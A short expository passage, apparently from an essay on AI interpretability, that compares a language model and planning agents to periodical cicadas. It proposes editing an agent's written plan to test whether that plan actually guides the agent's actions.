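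Some current systems, like periodical cicadas, reach the right ending without a stored endpoint. Gemma-2-2B reached its rhyme through local conditions, much as a nymph reaches its seventeenth year under Sota's rule. An agent that drops its plan and finishes the job by reacting to each result may be doing something similar over a much longer task. The Sokoban player, by contrast, stores moves before it makes them, and changing the stored moves changes what it does.

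Unlike cicadas, some agents write out in words what they are supposed to do next, and researchers can edit these plans. Suppose they replace the sixth step before an agent starts. If the agent carries out the new step, the written plan is guiding it. If it carries out the old step, something else is guiding it, and researchers would have to look for that in its activations.
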